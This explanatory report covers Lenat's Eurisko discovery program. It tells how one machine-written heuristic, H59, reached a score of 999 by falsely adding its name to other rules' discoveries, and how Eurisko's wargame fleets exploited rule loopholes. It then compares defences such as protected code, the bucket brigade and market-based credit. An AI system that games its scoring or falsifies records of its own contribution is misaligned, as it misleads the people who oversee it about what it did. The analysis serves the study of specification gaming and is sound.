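# Eurisko: a self-crediting heuristic, loophole-built fleets, and whether search in general finds loopholes

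## What Eurisko was and how it scored its own rules

Eurisko was a computer program for automated discovery. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began it in 1976 and ran it at Stanford University and at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) into the early 1980s. The name is Greek for "I discover". The program started with a set of concepts in a subject such as set theory, circuit design or a wargame, then generated new concepts, tested them and kept the ones that scored well. It treated its own rules of thumb the same way, generating new ones and scoring them alongside the concepts.

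This report covers two episodes from those years, both of which Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983). In one, a rule that Eurisko had written scored 999 out of 1000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. In the other, fleets of warships that Eurisko had designed won the American national tournament of a science-fiction wargame, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron* (TCS), in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting oddities in the game's rules.

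Researchers now use the term "specification gaming" for scoring well on a stated criterion while failing its purpose. A pupil who copies exam answers does this by getting a high mark without the learning it was supposed to measure. The self-crediting rule fits the definition easily. The fleets are a harder case, because they did what Lenat had entered them to do.

### Lenat and the Automated Mathematician

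Lenat (1950–2023) studied mathematics and physics at the University of Pennsylvania and earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to Stanford as an assistant professor in 1978, and consulted for Xerox PARC while he worked on Eurisko. From 1984 until his death he led Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form computers could use.

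Lenat's doctoral project was AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics (Lenat 1982, *The Nature of Heuristics*). In AM, and later in Eurisko, a heuristic is an if-then rule of thumb that proposes, changes or judges concepts. One of AM's heuristics took any function with two arguments of the same kind and proposed a new function in which the two arguments are equal. This rule turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. Another heuristic proposed looking at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme value. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it leads to the numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes.

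AM kept a list of small jobs, called its agenda, such as "fill in examples of set equality". Each job was listed with the reasons for doing it, and jobs with several good reasons rose to the top. The program took the top job and ran the heuristics relevant to it. These filled in facts, defined new concepts or added jobs to the list. In its longest run, which took one hour of processor time, AM defined about two hundred new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. It moved from sets to natural numbers, then to arithmetic and divisibility, and reached the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

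AM's results then got worse. It had moved into number theory with only heuristics about sets, and the share of useless definitions rose sharply. One of them was the class of numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat gave the program some concepts from plane geometry, the same decline soon followed, though adding geometry heuristics delayed it. He concluded that a new field needs its own heuristics, and AM had no way to create them.

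Lenat also had a practical motive. At the time, the commercial promise of AI was in expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement from a large store of facts and rules. The slow part of building one was getting the rules from the specialist. Lenat observed that experts asked for their rules of thumb usually deny having any or supply only a small fraction of them. A program that discovered heuristics could take over some of that work, so he tried to make heuristics another subject for an AM-like program to explore. This was much harder than he expected, and AM's methods produced mostly useless rules until he changed how the program stored them.

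### Units, slots and two kinds of worth

The new form was the unit. A unit is Eurisko's record for one concept or one rule, and a slot is a named property stored on it. The journalist George Johnson, who wrote about the program in the 1980s, compared a unit to a box containing slots full of information. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the TCS wargame, and he printed one of them, EnergyGun, in full. He had made it on 4 June 1981 by editing the unit for a nuclear missile. Some of its slots were these:

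| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | the classes to which energy guns belong |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | a second unit, which holds the gun's hit tables |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | in a recent run, one of nine weapons examined was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | the person who typed in the unit |
| MyWorth | 400 (initially 500) | how useful the unit has been to the program |
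| Worth | 100 (initially 500) | how useful energy guns are on a ship |

Most of the values were names of other units, so the units formed a network. If a fact about weapons in general changed, Lenat edited the unit for weapon types, and EnergyGun inherited the change the next time a rule looked it up.

The prefix "My" marks a property of the unit itself rather than of the thing it describes. MyCreator is whoever made the unit, while a slot called Creator would name the inventor of the energy gun. The two scores, which both run from 0 to 1000, differ in the same way. Worth, on this unit, rates how useful the energy gun is to a warship. MyWorth reflects how compact the unit has been, how little processor time it has wasted, how many interesting analogies the program has built on it and how many changes to it have proved useful. Lenat doesn't say how these factors are weighted.

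The two scores fell for different reasons. MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 after Eurisko chose EnergyGun as a candidate for modification and spent some time drawing analogies between it and other weapons, with little result. Worth dropped from 500 to 100 because ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles. Dozens of battles had shown that a ship could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to energy guns, and almost all the ships in the simulations then carried that armour.

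Eurisko also drew a lesson from the losses. Because energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, it produced the heuristic that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one of the ranges is probably not worth having in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but the guns had failed mainly because of the armour.

### Choosing a topic, a task and a rule

Eurisko ran as three nested loops, each with the same three steps: select something to work on, execute it, and carry out a post-mortem.

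The outermost loop selected a topic, such as games, number theory or device physics. Eurisko started with eight topics, each with its own agenda, and worked on one at a time for anywhere from minutes to, rarely, days of processor time. Lenat reasoned that fields of research tend to go quiet between bursts of discovery, so a program that left a topic as soon as the results thinned out would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

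Within a topic, the middle loop selected a task. The program had created one task for each unit in the wargame, including one called FocusOnEnergyGun. Before running the top task on the agenda, Eurisko re-examined the reasons for it. If the task's rating fell below that of the second, the program put it back in the list and examined the next one. It could safely ignore the tasks further down, because reasons go stale and rarely improve while a task waits, so re-examining those tasks would almost never have raised their ratings.

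The innermost loop selected heuristics. For a task about energy guns, the program collected the rules attached to that unit and to the more general units above it, such as the one for weapons. This kept the number of candidates small, roughly the logarithm of the total. How the program ordered and ran them depended on circumstances, including the time remaining and the number of rules in play. All else being equal, it preferred a specific rule to a more general version of it. It also favored rules that were faster, interrupted the user less often, had higher Worth, or were older. A high Worth therefore made a rule more likely to run but did not guarantee it.

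After a task ended, Eurisko ran a post-mortem that recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used, and checked whether the reasons for the task still held. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed. The post-mortem on a single rule was simpler and mainly recorded the time and memory it had used and the units it had created.

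Lenat stored even this loop as units, partly so that the program could rewrite its own control code, but he reports that its attempts to do so always produced bugs. The arrangement also let Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing and, using the average and variance of the time and space each function took, flag a run that looked like an infinite loop.

### Rules that act on rules

In AM, each heuristic was a block of Lisp code that AM could run but not inspect or change. In Eurisko, a heuristic was a unit like any other, with its conditions and actions spread over many small slots. One that Lenat printed, Generalize-Rare-Predicate, applies to predicates, which are tests that come out true or false. Its condition slots require that the test come out true less than 5 per cent as often as the average one, and that at least ten seconds of processor time be available. Its action slots add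 a task to the agenda to look for more general versions of the test. They also lower the test's Worth score by 10 per cent, lower the scores of its narrower versions by 50 per cent, and raise those of its broader versions by 20 per cent.

The rule has its own Worth, 600, and a record of its past results. The record contains one good example, turning "these two sets are equal" into "these two sets have the same length", and one bad example, turning it into "these two sets have the same first element".

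Since rules and concepts shared a format, a rule could act on either. Lenat's simplest illustration is a heuristic numbered H12: if an operation has always given many worthless results, lower its Worth. The operation may be mathematical, such as composing two functions, or it may be another heuristic. In principle, H12 could have lowered its own Worth. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules to govern the others, but Eurisko later defined one. The distinction stayed because running a rule on other rules usually takes much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Testing a new rule may mean making and testing a dozen concepts.

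The energy gun's Worth depended on simulated battles, whose results did not depend on the program's own records. A heuristic works only inside the program, so its Worth has to come from records of what it has contributed there. That makes a heuristic's Worth more like the gun's MyWorth than the gun's Worth.

The best evidence that these scores carried real information comes from an experiment with another heuristic, H13. This rule proposed that when an operation is useful only occasionally, the program should try making narrower versions of it. H13 was itself useful only occasionally, and so it came to apply to itself. It produced 298 variants:

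- 2 were potentially more useful than the original.
- 4 looked narrower but were exactly equivalent to it.
- 180 applied in fewer situations and did the same thing there.
- 107 were so narrow that they would essentially never run.
- 5 were wrong, and would have done more harm than good.

Lenat then ran Eurisko again from the beginning, adding only the four new heuristics that the program had given the highest Worth. This time H13 and its replacements produced 39 variants, still including the two promising ones. Redundant variants fell from 180 to 9, and inert ones from 107 to 20. The program worked on 75 tasks instead of 500 and used 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. So a high Worth did pick out rules that improved the search. But harmful variants fell only from 5 to 4, and Lenat found that he could remove those only by writing more rules by hand.

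One of the four high-scoring rules had begun as a repair. Eurisko had tried to generalise H13 by altering a condition slot that contained two tests joined by "and", which in effect deleted the second test. The mutant rule then ran when it should not have, and generated many new tasks and, eventually, new concepts. The sudden build-up of uninvestigated concepts triggered a different heuristic, which deleted the mutant and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented it. The one that survived forbade replacing "and" in the condition of a heuristic. Lenat called rules of this sort "compiled hindsight".

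### What "symbolic" means here

Historians of AI would class Eurisko as a symbolic program, meaning that its knowledge consisted of explicit statements a person could read, like the condition and action slots above. It contained no neural network (a web of numerical weights that training adjusts), and Lenat did not fit a statistical model to a dataset. When a rule behaved strangely, he could read its slots to work out what it did.

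Eurisko learned by writing new rules and changing scores, and a person could read both the new rules and the rules that changed the scores. In a companion paper, Lenat (1983) surveyed learning from rote memorisation to inductive inference, and put the discovery of new heuristics at the inductive end. Eurisko used statistics in the ordinary sense of keeping tallies, but it had no general procedure for fitting parameters to data. Worth was a number that rules raised or lowered by stated percentages, and rarity was an observed frequency. Units stored counts of good and bad examples, along with average running times. Some new rules of doubtful quality ran only part of the time while Eurisko gathered a record of their performance.

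Those scores raised the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which of several contributing rules or actions deserve the reward for a result. The problem was large even in AM, where each small discovery relied on between 20 and 50 heuristics and a typical heuristic played an integral part in several hundred discoveries. The lesson Eurisko drew from the energy guns shows how easily blame can fall on the wrong feature, even when the battle results are accurate. For heuristics, one phase of the program's cycle assigned credit and blame, and that phase needed a record of which rules had helped to produce what. Eurisko kept its records in slots on units, and its heuristics routinely changed such slots.

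## The heuristic that took credit for other rules' discoveries

The self-crediting rule, H59, was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited by the score, but when they examined the rule they could not see why it scored so high. They found out only when they monitored it as it ran and saw it add its name to each new conjecture of high worth.

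Lenat tells the story in six sentences, three on what happened and three on how hard it was to prevent. He gives it as an example of the strange bugs that can appear once a program writes rules as well as concepts. The passage is about "heuretics", his name for the study of heuristics.

Eurisko's rules were readable, but reading H59 was not enough, probably because nothing in it explained its score. Adding a name to a list looks like routine bookkeeping, and it raised H59's score only because of what other rules produced and how the program rewarded the names on the list.

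### From a name on a list to a score of 999

The mechanism probably worked like this:

1. A productive rule proposes a conjecture, and Eurisko gives the conjecture a high worth.
2. Eurisko records which rules discovered it, and H59 adds itself to the record.
3. The scoring process gives credit to every rule named there.
4. H59's Worth rises.
5. H59 then runs more readily and reaches more conjectures.

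Lenat reports the second and fourth steps directly. He doesn't describe the third, but adding H59's name could have raised its score only if something in the program rewarded the rules on the list. In *Comparative Ecology*, a paper on evolution in computer systems, Miller and Drexler (1988) explicitly say that the program also rated H59 as interesting because it appeared as a creator of interesting things. The fifth step follows from Eurisko's general preference for high-Worth rules, though Lenat never says that H59 ran more often as its score rose. The score could have climbed without that step, provided H59 kept running.

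The numbers in this example of H59's advantage are invented, since Lenat gives no figure except the 999. Suppose ten ordinary rules each make one discovery per cycle, and every named discoverer receives 10 points. All the rules start at 500 points and stop at 999. H59 makes no discoveries itself, but it adds its name to all ten, so it earns 100 points a cycle while each ordinary rule earns 10.

| Cycle | Worth of an ordinary rule | Worth of H59 |
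|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 510 | 600 |
| 3 | 530 | 800 |
| 5 | 550 | 999 |
| 50 | 999 | 999 |

H59 reaches the cap in 5 cycles, while an ordinary rule needs 50. The difference is tenfold because the work of ten rules is credited to H59, so it would reach the cap even sooner in a larger and more productive population.

H59 would keep its advantage even if credit were shared. If the 10 points for each discovery were split equally among the rules named on it, H59 would earn 50 points a cycle and reach the cap in 10 cycles. The rule that made the discovery would earn 5 points a cycle and need 100 cycles. H59's points would also now come out of the other rules' credit. H59 would rise more slowly if its name were added to only two of the ten discoveries, at the full 10 points each, but it would still reach the cap in 25 cycles, half the time needed by a rule credited only for its own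 discoveries.

### Why the program's records did not expose it

Lenat wanted records of who or what had made each unit so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, for example among all the units that one person had typed in. Those records were useful only if they were accurate, and H59 made them less accurate. A heuristic that looked for patterns in the discoveries credited to H59 would have been examining a sample of discoveries made by other rules.

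The checks Lenat describes were aimed at other kinds of error. When a rule stored a value, the storing function could record how the value was justified, but his example concerns precision, with a value calculated hastily from rough figures to be treated as doubtful. Each type of slot also had a unit specifying what kind of entry belonged there. A heuristic's name was presumably a valid entry in a list of discoverers, so checking the type of entry could not establish whether that heuristic had contributed to the discovery.

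An extra name in the list of contributors would not have looked odd either, because long lists were normal if discoveries in Eurisko drew on as many heuristics as those in AM. The post-mortem on each rule did record how many new units the rule had created, and for H59 that number may well have been zero. A Worth of 999 for a rule that had created nothing would have been a strong clue, but Lenat doesn't mention any heuristic that compared the two numbers.

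He says this general type of "finessing" was particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard placed in it. He eventually moved a small amount of code into a protected layer that the rules could not modify. His wording suggests there may have been other cases, but H59 is the only one he describes.

### What Lenat left out

Lenat prints other Eurisko units slot by slot, but not H59. He doesn't say which rule produced it or by what change, what Worth it started with, how long it ran, or which subject the program was studying. The source code found after his death is separate evidence.

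He gives no date for the episode, but the heuristics' numbers may help place it. He added rules H61, H62 and H63 by hand for the TCS wargame, and he was typing in units for that game by June 1981. If he numbered heuristics in the order they were created, H59 is older than those three.

The largest gap in the evidence is what H59 displaced. The rule must have used some processor time, but adding a name is a small job. It could have done more harm through decisions based on Worth. When Lenat restarted Eurisko in the experiment with H13, he carried over the four new heuristics with the highest scores. A rule like H59 in that pool would have taken one of the four places from a rule that improved the search. Lenat reports no such loss, and without a record of what ran before and after H59 appeared, nobody can say how much damage it did.

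Two early retellings add details and differ slightly from Lenat's account. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a rule that searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. In Miller and Drexler's version, the rule listed itself as a creator of other heuristics. In Lenat's own account, it put its name on conjectures. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, and Miller worked at Xerox PARC, where Lenat had run the program, but none of the three writers describes seeing the rule.

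The effect on other rules' credit depends on which slot H59 changed. In the units that Lenat printed, MyCreator holds a single name, so if H59 overwrote that name, the real creator lost its credit altogether. If H59 added a name to a list, the real discoverers kept their credit, as in the table above. Lenat wrote that the rule put itself down as "one of the discoverers", which makes the list more likely.

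### What makes a rule parasitic

A heuristic is parasitic if its score rises because of results that other rules produced, and those rules would have reached the same results just as well and just as soon without it. The natural test is to run the program again with the heuristic removed. If the other rules still make the same discoveries without delay, the heuristic did not contribute to them.

A useless rule fails the first condition, because it contributes nothing and gains nothing. The scoring worked properly for several very general problem-solving methods in Eurisko, such as hill climbing, which keeps making whatever small change improves a result. Lenat reports that few of these ever produced anything useful and that their Worths were fairly low as a result.

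A lucky rule produces the result, but for reasons that may not hold next time. When Eurisko was studying Lisp, the language in which it was written, one heuristic suggested speeding up EQUAL, a function that checks whether two structures have the same contents, by first trying EQ, a quicker and stricter test. To Lenat's surprise, this worked. A bug in that version of Lisp had made EQUAL much slower than EQ when its two arguments were identical. The bug was fixed immediately. The heuristic had earned its credit, but much of its success came from a bug nobody had known about.

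A rule that helps other rules without discovering anything itself is the hardest kind to distinguish from a parasite. For example, the rule that forbade replacing "and" in a heuristic's condition prevented bad mutations, so its benefits appeared entirely in the work of other rules. It would count as a parasite if the term covered every rule that gets credit but makes no discoveries. Yet it was one of the four rules behind the savings in Lenat's H13 rerun. Lenat did not test it separately, but the comparison is the right kind of evidence that a helper deserves its score.

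H59 clearly meets the first condition. On the second, Lenat explains how the rule got its score but never says that the rule did nothing else. Johnson made that claim, writing that the heuristic "performed no useful function". He is very probably right, because Lenat's team looked for something valuable in the rule and reported only the added name. Rerunning Eurisko without H59 would have settled the question, but Lenat doesn't mention doing so.

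Whether a rule is parasitic also depends on how the program assigns credit. If Eurisko had ignored the list of discoverers when it set Worth, the same rule would still have corrupted the records, but doing so would not have raised its own Worth.

### From "finessing" to parasites and viruses

The biological language came after Lenat's paper. In 1983 Lenat called the episode a "bug", in quotation marks, and described rules finessing the evaluation mechanism. In 1984 Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, learned how to cheat.

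In 1988, Miller and Drexler described Eurisko as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for processing time, and defined parasites as systems that consume resources and return nothing of value. Their definition is broader than the one above because it also covers the infinite loops that, by their account, Eurisko kept finding ways to enter during long runs. Johnson mentions one such case, a mutant heuristic that did little except trigger itself repeatedly. Such a rule wastes processing time without relying on other rules' discoveries.

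Miller and Drexler also thought that the problem was not limited to one heuristic. A high score entitled a heuristic to more of the machine's time, and Eurisko's heuristics could raise each other's scores. If the program simply banned heuristics from rewarding themselves, they argued, groups of heuristics that rewarded one another would arise instead. A heuristic that regularly got high scores from another would benefit from passing some of its resources back, which would give the one that scored it favourably more influence. They called this a kickback. In a table comparing different ecosystems, they listed self-rewarding heuristics as Eurisko's typical "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that no rival can displace once it dominates.

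H59 is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. It was falsely recorded as a conjecture's discoverer, but the conjecture's worth was set elsewhere and may have been accurate. H59 also needed productive rules around it, since a population containing only copies of H59 would have had no conjectures to take credit for. For self-reward to take over completely, the rules would have to inflate the worth of conjectures as well as take credit for them. Miller and Drexler describe no case in which a group of Eurisko's rules did both, and they present many of their paper's points as hypotheses to be tested.

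The Eurisko entry on LessWrong, a website for discussion of reasoning and AI, says that some of the discovered heuristics resembled viruses. Its example is a rule that named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics and so got used more often. "Parasite" is the better word for that behaviour, because H59 spread only its name. A virus gets its host to make copies of it, and Lenat mentions no copies of the rule.

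"Cheat" suggests an intention to deceive, but the episode can be explained without one. Eurisko sometimes generalised a rule by deleting one of its conditions. Suppose a rule added its own name to a conjecture's list of discoverers if the conjecture was new, had high worth, and had been proposed by that rule. Without the last condition, the rule would add its name to every new conjecture of high worth. Nobody reports that H59 arose in this way, but the example shows how small a change would have been enough. The scoring process would then have raised the rule's Worth, whether or not the rule contained a goal or any representation of Lenat or the scoring system. The false entries misled people for a while, as a mislabelled laboratory sample would, but that doesn't show an intention to deceive.

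"Learned" is doubtful too. As far as anyone reports, H59 did the same thing from the start, and only its score changed.

### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

After H59, Lenat describes a second bug, which he considered even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program, Eurisko wrote a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The heuristic was itself machine-made, so it also applied to itself. By luck, Eurisko picked it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

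To pick out machine-made heuristics, the rule needed a record of where each one came from, which is the same kind of information that H59 had falsified. Lenat doesn't say which slot the rule consulted, but MyCreator would have worked.

A popular version of the story comes from Forsyth's *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* (1984), which took it as a sign of "rudimentary self-consciousness". In his version, Eurisko noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, made a rule to delete any machine-made rule, and luckily erased that rule first. The motive is plausible, because Eurisko did look for patterns in its records, but Lenat mentions only an experiment and doesn't explain what prompted it. Lenat also describes the rule as "one of the first" erased, not the first. A few other rules may have been erased before it, but he doesn't say whether any were or whether he restored them.

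If Eurisko had deleted its machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted half of the others before it reached the one that triggered the deletions.

People on the project had already thought of something similar. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization*, a project description from April 1980, gives the example of a heuristic that destroys any unit for which the program has to keep too many running statistics, and says the rule might eventually apply to itself. The example is hypothetical and its condition is different, so it doesn't confirm the later event, but it shows that self-deletion was a foreseeable result of storing rules in the same form as everything else and letting them act on each other.

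The self-deleting rule could have done more harm than H59 by removing every useful heuristic that Eurisko had written. But nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it was parasitic, gaining Worth from the rules it targeted.

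## Parasitic rules in other systems and the defences against them

Lenat added the protected layer because H59 had falsely credited itself with discoveries. He describes the layer in a single sentence, without listing what he put in it or saying whether any rule later bypassed it.

The same problem can arise wherever several rules contribute to a result and share the reward. It occurred in the rule-learning systems of the 1980s, and similar problems appeared later in a population of self-copying programs and in an AI agent that edits its own code. Some defences restrict what a rule can change, as Lenat's did. Others change how credit is assigned, so that a rule that contributes nothing eventually runs out of credit.

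### What a protected layer blocks

H59 changed the list of discoverers that the scoring formula read, so protecting only the formula would not have stopped it. Lenat would have had to protect the list as well, for example by letting only the rule interpreter (the code that ran the rules) write to it, and having the interpreter record only the rule that was running when each conjecture was created.

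Even then, a rule could earn undeserved credit through actions the program allowed. Suppose a rule slightly rewords each new conjecture of high worth and submits the result as a new conjecture. The interpreter would correctly record that rule as the discoverer, so the rule would get credit for another rule's idea without changing any protected code.

Eurisko had a partial defence against this, which Lenat had built for a different reason. Many of the "new" concepts it generated were equivalent to ones it already had. Each unit therefore listed the slots that defined it, and each of those slots had its own method of comparison. Two definitions that joined the same tests with "and" matched even if the tests were in a different order. To compare two procedures, the program could run both on sample inputs and check whether the answers agreed. Lenat found this satisfactory in practice but did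 not claim to have solved the general problem. A complete solution is impossible, because no program can decide for every pair of procedures whether they always give the same answers.

Extending the protected layer also makes the system less adaptable. Some of Eurisko's rules, such as H12, changed other rules' Worth as part of their normal work. Miller and Drexler argued that a frozen layer could solve the problem of parasites only if it contained everything that assigned value. A large part of the system would then have to keep its initial design even as the rest of the program changed.

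That objection is right in principle, but how much Eurisko would have lost depends on what was frozen. The program's attempts to rewrite its own control code had always produced bugs, so it would have lost very little if that code were frozen. Freezing every rule that judged other rules would have been a much greater loss, because Lenat wanted the program to discover heuristics about heuristics.

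Lenat himself was another safeguard. During the wargame runs, he reviewed the results after roughly every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding the ones he understood and liked. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, repeat the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and prune unproductive heuristics, and had no autonomous way of assigning credit. Schmidhuber is a co-author of the survey and was proposing his own self-improving systems in 1987, so he is not a neutral judge. But the case of H59 supports his criticism, because people, not Eurisko, worked out that its score was undeserved.

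### Rules that pay one another

John Holland, the American computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, was working on credit assignment in the same period. His classifier systems consist of many simple if-then rules, called classifiers, which communicate through a shared list of messages. When a message matches a rule's condition, the rule can fire and post its own message, which may trigger another rule or make the system act. A genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining and mutating the strong ones.

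Each rule has a strength, which plays much the same part as Worth in Eurisko. Holland's method for adjusting it, the bucket brigade, makes rules pay for their turn to act:

1. Every rule whose condition matches a current message bids a fraction of its strength.
2. Rules with higher bids are more likely to fire, and each one that fires pays its bid.
3. The payment goes to the rules that posted the messages it matched.
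4. If the system's action earns a reward from outside, the rules active at that moment receive it.

Over many runs, the reward moves back from the last rule in a sequence to the first. The program does not have to store the whole sequence, because each rule passes reward only to its immediate suppliers.

In an invented example, rule A posts a message that triggers rule B, B posts one that triggers rule C, and C's action earns 100 points. Each rule bids 10 per cent of its strength. C's strength settles at 1,000, where its bid equals the 100 points it earns. That bid goes to B, so B also settles at 1,000, and so does A for the same reason.

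If a new rule P fires whenever B does and posts a message that also happens to match C's condition, C's payment is split equally between B and P. A message from the system's sensors triggers P, so P's bid does not go to any other rule.

| Rule | Income per run without P | Final strength without P | Income per run with P | Final strength with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
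| B | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| P | none | none | 50 | 500 |

P is a parasite by the test in the previous section, because C would have fired just as soon without it. Besides taking income, P can lead the system to choose a worse action. Suppose a rival to B leads directly to a different action that earns only 60 points. The rival settles at a strength of 600 and bids 60, while B now bids only 50. The system will therefore tend to choose the rival and earn 60 points instead of 100.

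In this example, C gave its suppliers 100 points and no new points were created, but half of the 100 went to the wrong supplier. The bucket brigade could not check whether C needed both messages.

The fourth step allows a rule that resembles H59 even more closely. If every active rule shares in the outside reward, a rule with a very general condition can be active most of the time and collect a share whenever the system does something right. Like H59, it gains by being on the list when the system assigns credit. Unlike H59, it gives up some credit each time it bids, but it may lose less this way than it gains from the reward.

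The genetic algorithm adds another difficulty, because A, B and C depend on one another to earn the reward but compete for the chance to produce new rules. A strong C can therefore crowd out the B that it needs. Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg discussed this conflict in a critical review of classifier systems in 1989, and suggested joining cooperating rules into "corporations" that would reproduce together. That would protect B from C, but would not necessarily protect either of them from P, which would be copied along with them if it had joined the corporation.

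### Tierra's parasites

Parasites can also evolve where nothing assigns credit. In 1990 the American ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held short machine-code programs that copied themselves. The copies sometimes contained errors, and the system deleted old or faulty programs to make room. Ray did not score the programs. A variant became common by copying itself faster or lasting longer than the others.

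Ray started the population with a program 80 instructions long. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost their copying code and reproduced by running that of a longer neighbour. They took less time to copy because they were short, but they could not reproduce without longer programs nearby.

Tierra protected programs by letting each one write only to its own block of memory and to the space set aside for its offspring, so a parasite could not alter its host. But a program could read and execute code in other programs' blocks, which was all the parasites needed. Some of the longer programs later evolved to take over a parasite's processor time when it ran their copying code, and they used that time to copy themselves.

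Unlike H59, Tierra's parasites made copies of themselves. Tierra had no score to game, and Ray had not set the programs a task that the parasites failed to do. The case is still relevant to Lenat's remedy because Tierra prevented programs from changing each other's code, but parasites could still run that code to copy themselves.

### Credit that rules cannot create

Rules in Eurisko could have rewarded one another without limit only because one rule's Worth could rise without another's falling. Miller and Drexler proposed replacing such scores with a currency that rules could transfer but not create. Each heuristic would pay for its processor time, storage and any services from other heuristics.

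Suppose two rules hold 100 units each and do nothing except pay each other, and each exchange costs 1 unit for processor time. They start with 200 units between them, so after 200 exchanges they have none, however they divide the money. The same argument applies to a group of any size, since a group can gain money only from outside. The charge for processor time therefore bankrupts a group whose members only pay each other, and nobody has to identify the members or understand what they are doing.

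Conservation alone would not have stopped H59, which took credit from a process that rewarded every heuristic on a list. Another part of Miller and Drexler's proposal addresses this. When several heuristics create a new one, they become its stockholders and divide its later earnings under an agreement made beforehand. H59 could not have become a stockholder just by writing its name down, because it would have needed the agreement of the heuristics that did the work.

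A market of this kind still needs some protected code. Without it, a rule could raise its own balance without earning anything, or edit another rule's contracts to take credit for that rule's work, as H59 did. But the protected code can be simple, because it only has to enforce ownership and keep the accounts. It doesn't have to evaluate the heuristics.

Miller and Drexler wanted the money to come from people or other systems outside, who would pay only for final results. Heuristics could act as investors, paying now for work that they predicted would be valuable later. The criteria for judging unfinished work could then keep changing, because a heuristic that judged it badly would lose its own money.

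Eric Baum, an American computer scientist, built a learning system on similar principles in the 1990s and called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It consists of many small programs, or agents, each with its own money. At every step the agents bid for the right to act on the world. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and in effect owns the world. It takes an action, keeps any reward that results, and then sells the world to the next winner for the amount that agent bid.

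In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claimed three benefits for this price mechanism. First, the price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent. Second, the agent with the highest estimate acts next. Third, and most relevant to parasites, a new agent can enter the market if and only if it is expected to be more useful than its direct competitors.

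Another example with invented numbers shows why. Agent A sells the world to B for 50 points, B improves it and sells it to C for 80, and C finishes the job and earns 100. B has gained 30 points and C has gained 20. Suppose that P, which does nothing, tries to get between A and B. It has to outbid B, so it pays 51. P has changed nothing, so B still offers only 50, and P loses a point every time it takes part. In the bucket brigade, P got half of a payment by acting alongside B, but here only one agent acts at a time, and it has to buy the world from the one before it.

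The protection depends on accurate prices. Suppose P makes a change that looks like progress to an inexperienced agent, D, but isn't. D pays 70 for the world and can resell it to B for only 50. P gains 19 points on each deal and D loses 20. If D began with 100 points, it has only 60 after two deals and can't afford a third. P has made 38 points by then and goes back to losing money unless it finds another buyer like D. Miller and Drexler expected roughly this pattern in computational markets: fraud would be profitable at first, then decline as careless buyers lost their money. They did not think simple rules could eliminate fraud, because detecting every case would require understanding every promise one program might make to another.

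Conserving money did not prevent Hayek from searching productively. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) began with agents made of random code. Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high in Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which a program moves blocks between stacks to reproduce a target stack. Competing methods managed at most 8 blocks. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a randomly scrambled Rubik's cube. The comparison with other methods doesn't show how much of this success came from the payment rules, because Hayek differed from those methods in other ways too.

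Baum knew the Eurisko case. His later work on Hayek cites Lenat's 1983 paper and Miller and Drexler's proposal for a market-based successor. He did not run Eurisko's heuristics under Hayek's rules, so nobody knows how well they would have survived.

A market might also have bankrupted some useful rules. The rule that forbade replacing "and" benefited the whole population, so each rule would do best if another paid for it. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Miller and Drexler conceded that a market cannot solve it for true public goods, which benefit everyone whether they pay or not. They also thought that many apparent public goods could be turned into services for sale. For example, a rule that creates new heuristics might pay for a warning before it made a risky change. Without such payments, a system strict enough to bankrupt H59 could also bankrupt the rule that protected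 "and".

Conserving money also does not ensure that the outside reward is for the right thing. If people pay for a result that exploits a loophole, Hayek's auction can divide the payment fairly among the agents that found the loophole.

### Systems that edit themselves

Many recent systems avoid sharing credit among rules by scoring whole programs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model to write new versions of a short program. A separate evaluator runs each version on a fixed test, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. The generated program has no list of contributors to falsify. A useless line can survive inside a program that scores well, but it gets no score of its own and no extra influence over what the system does next.

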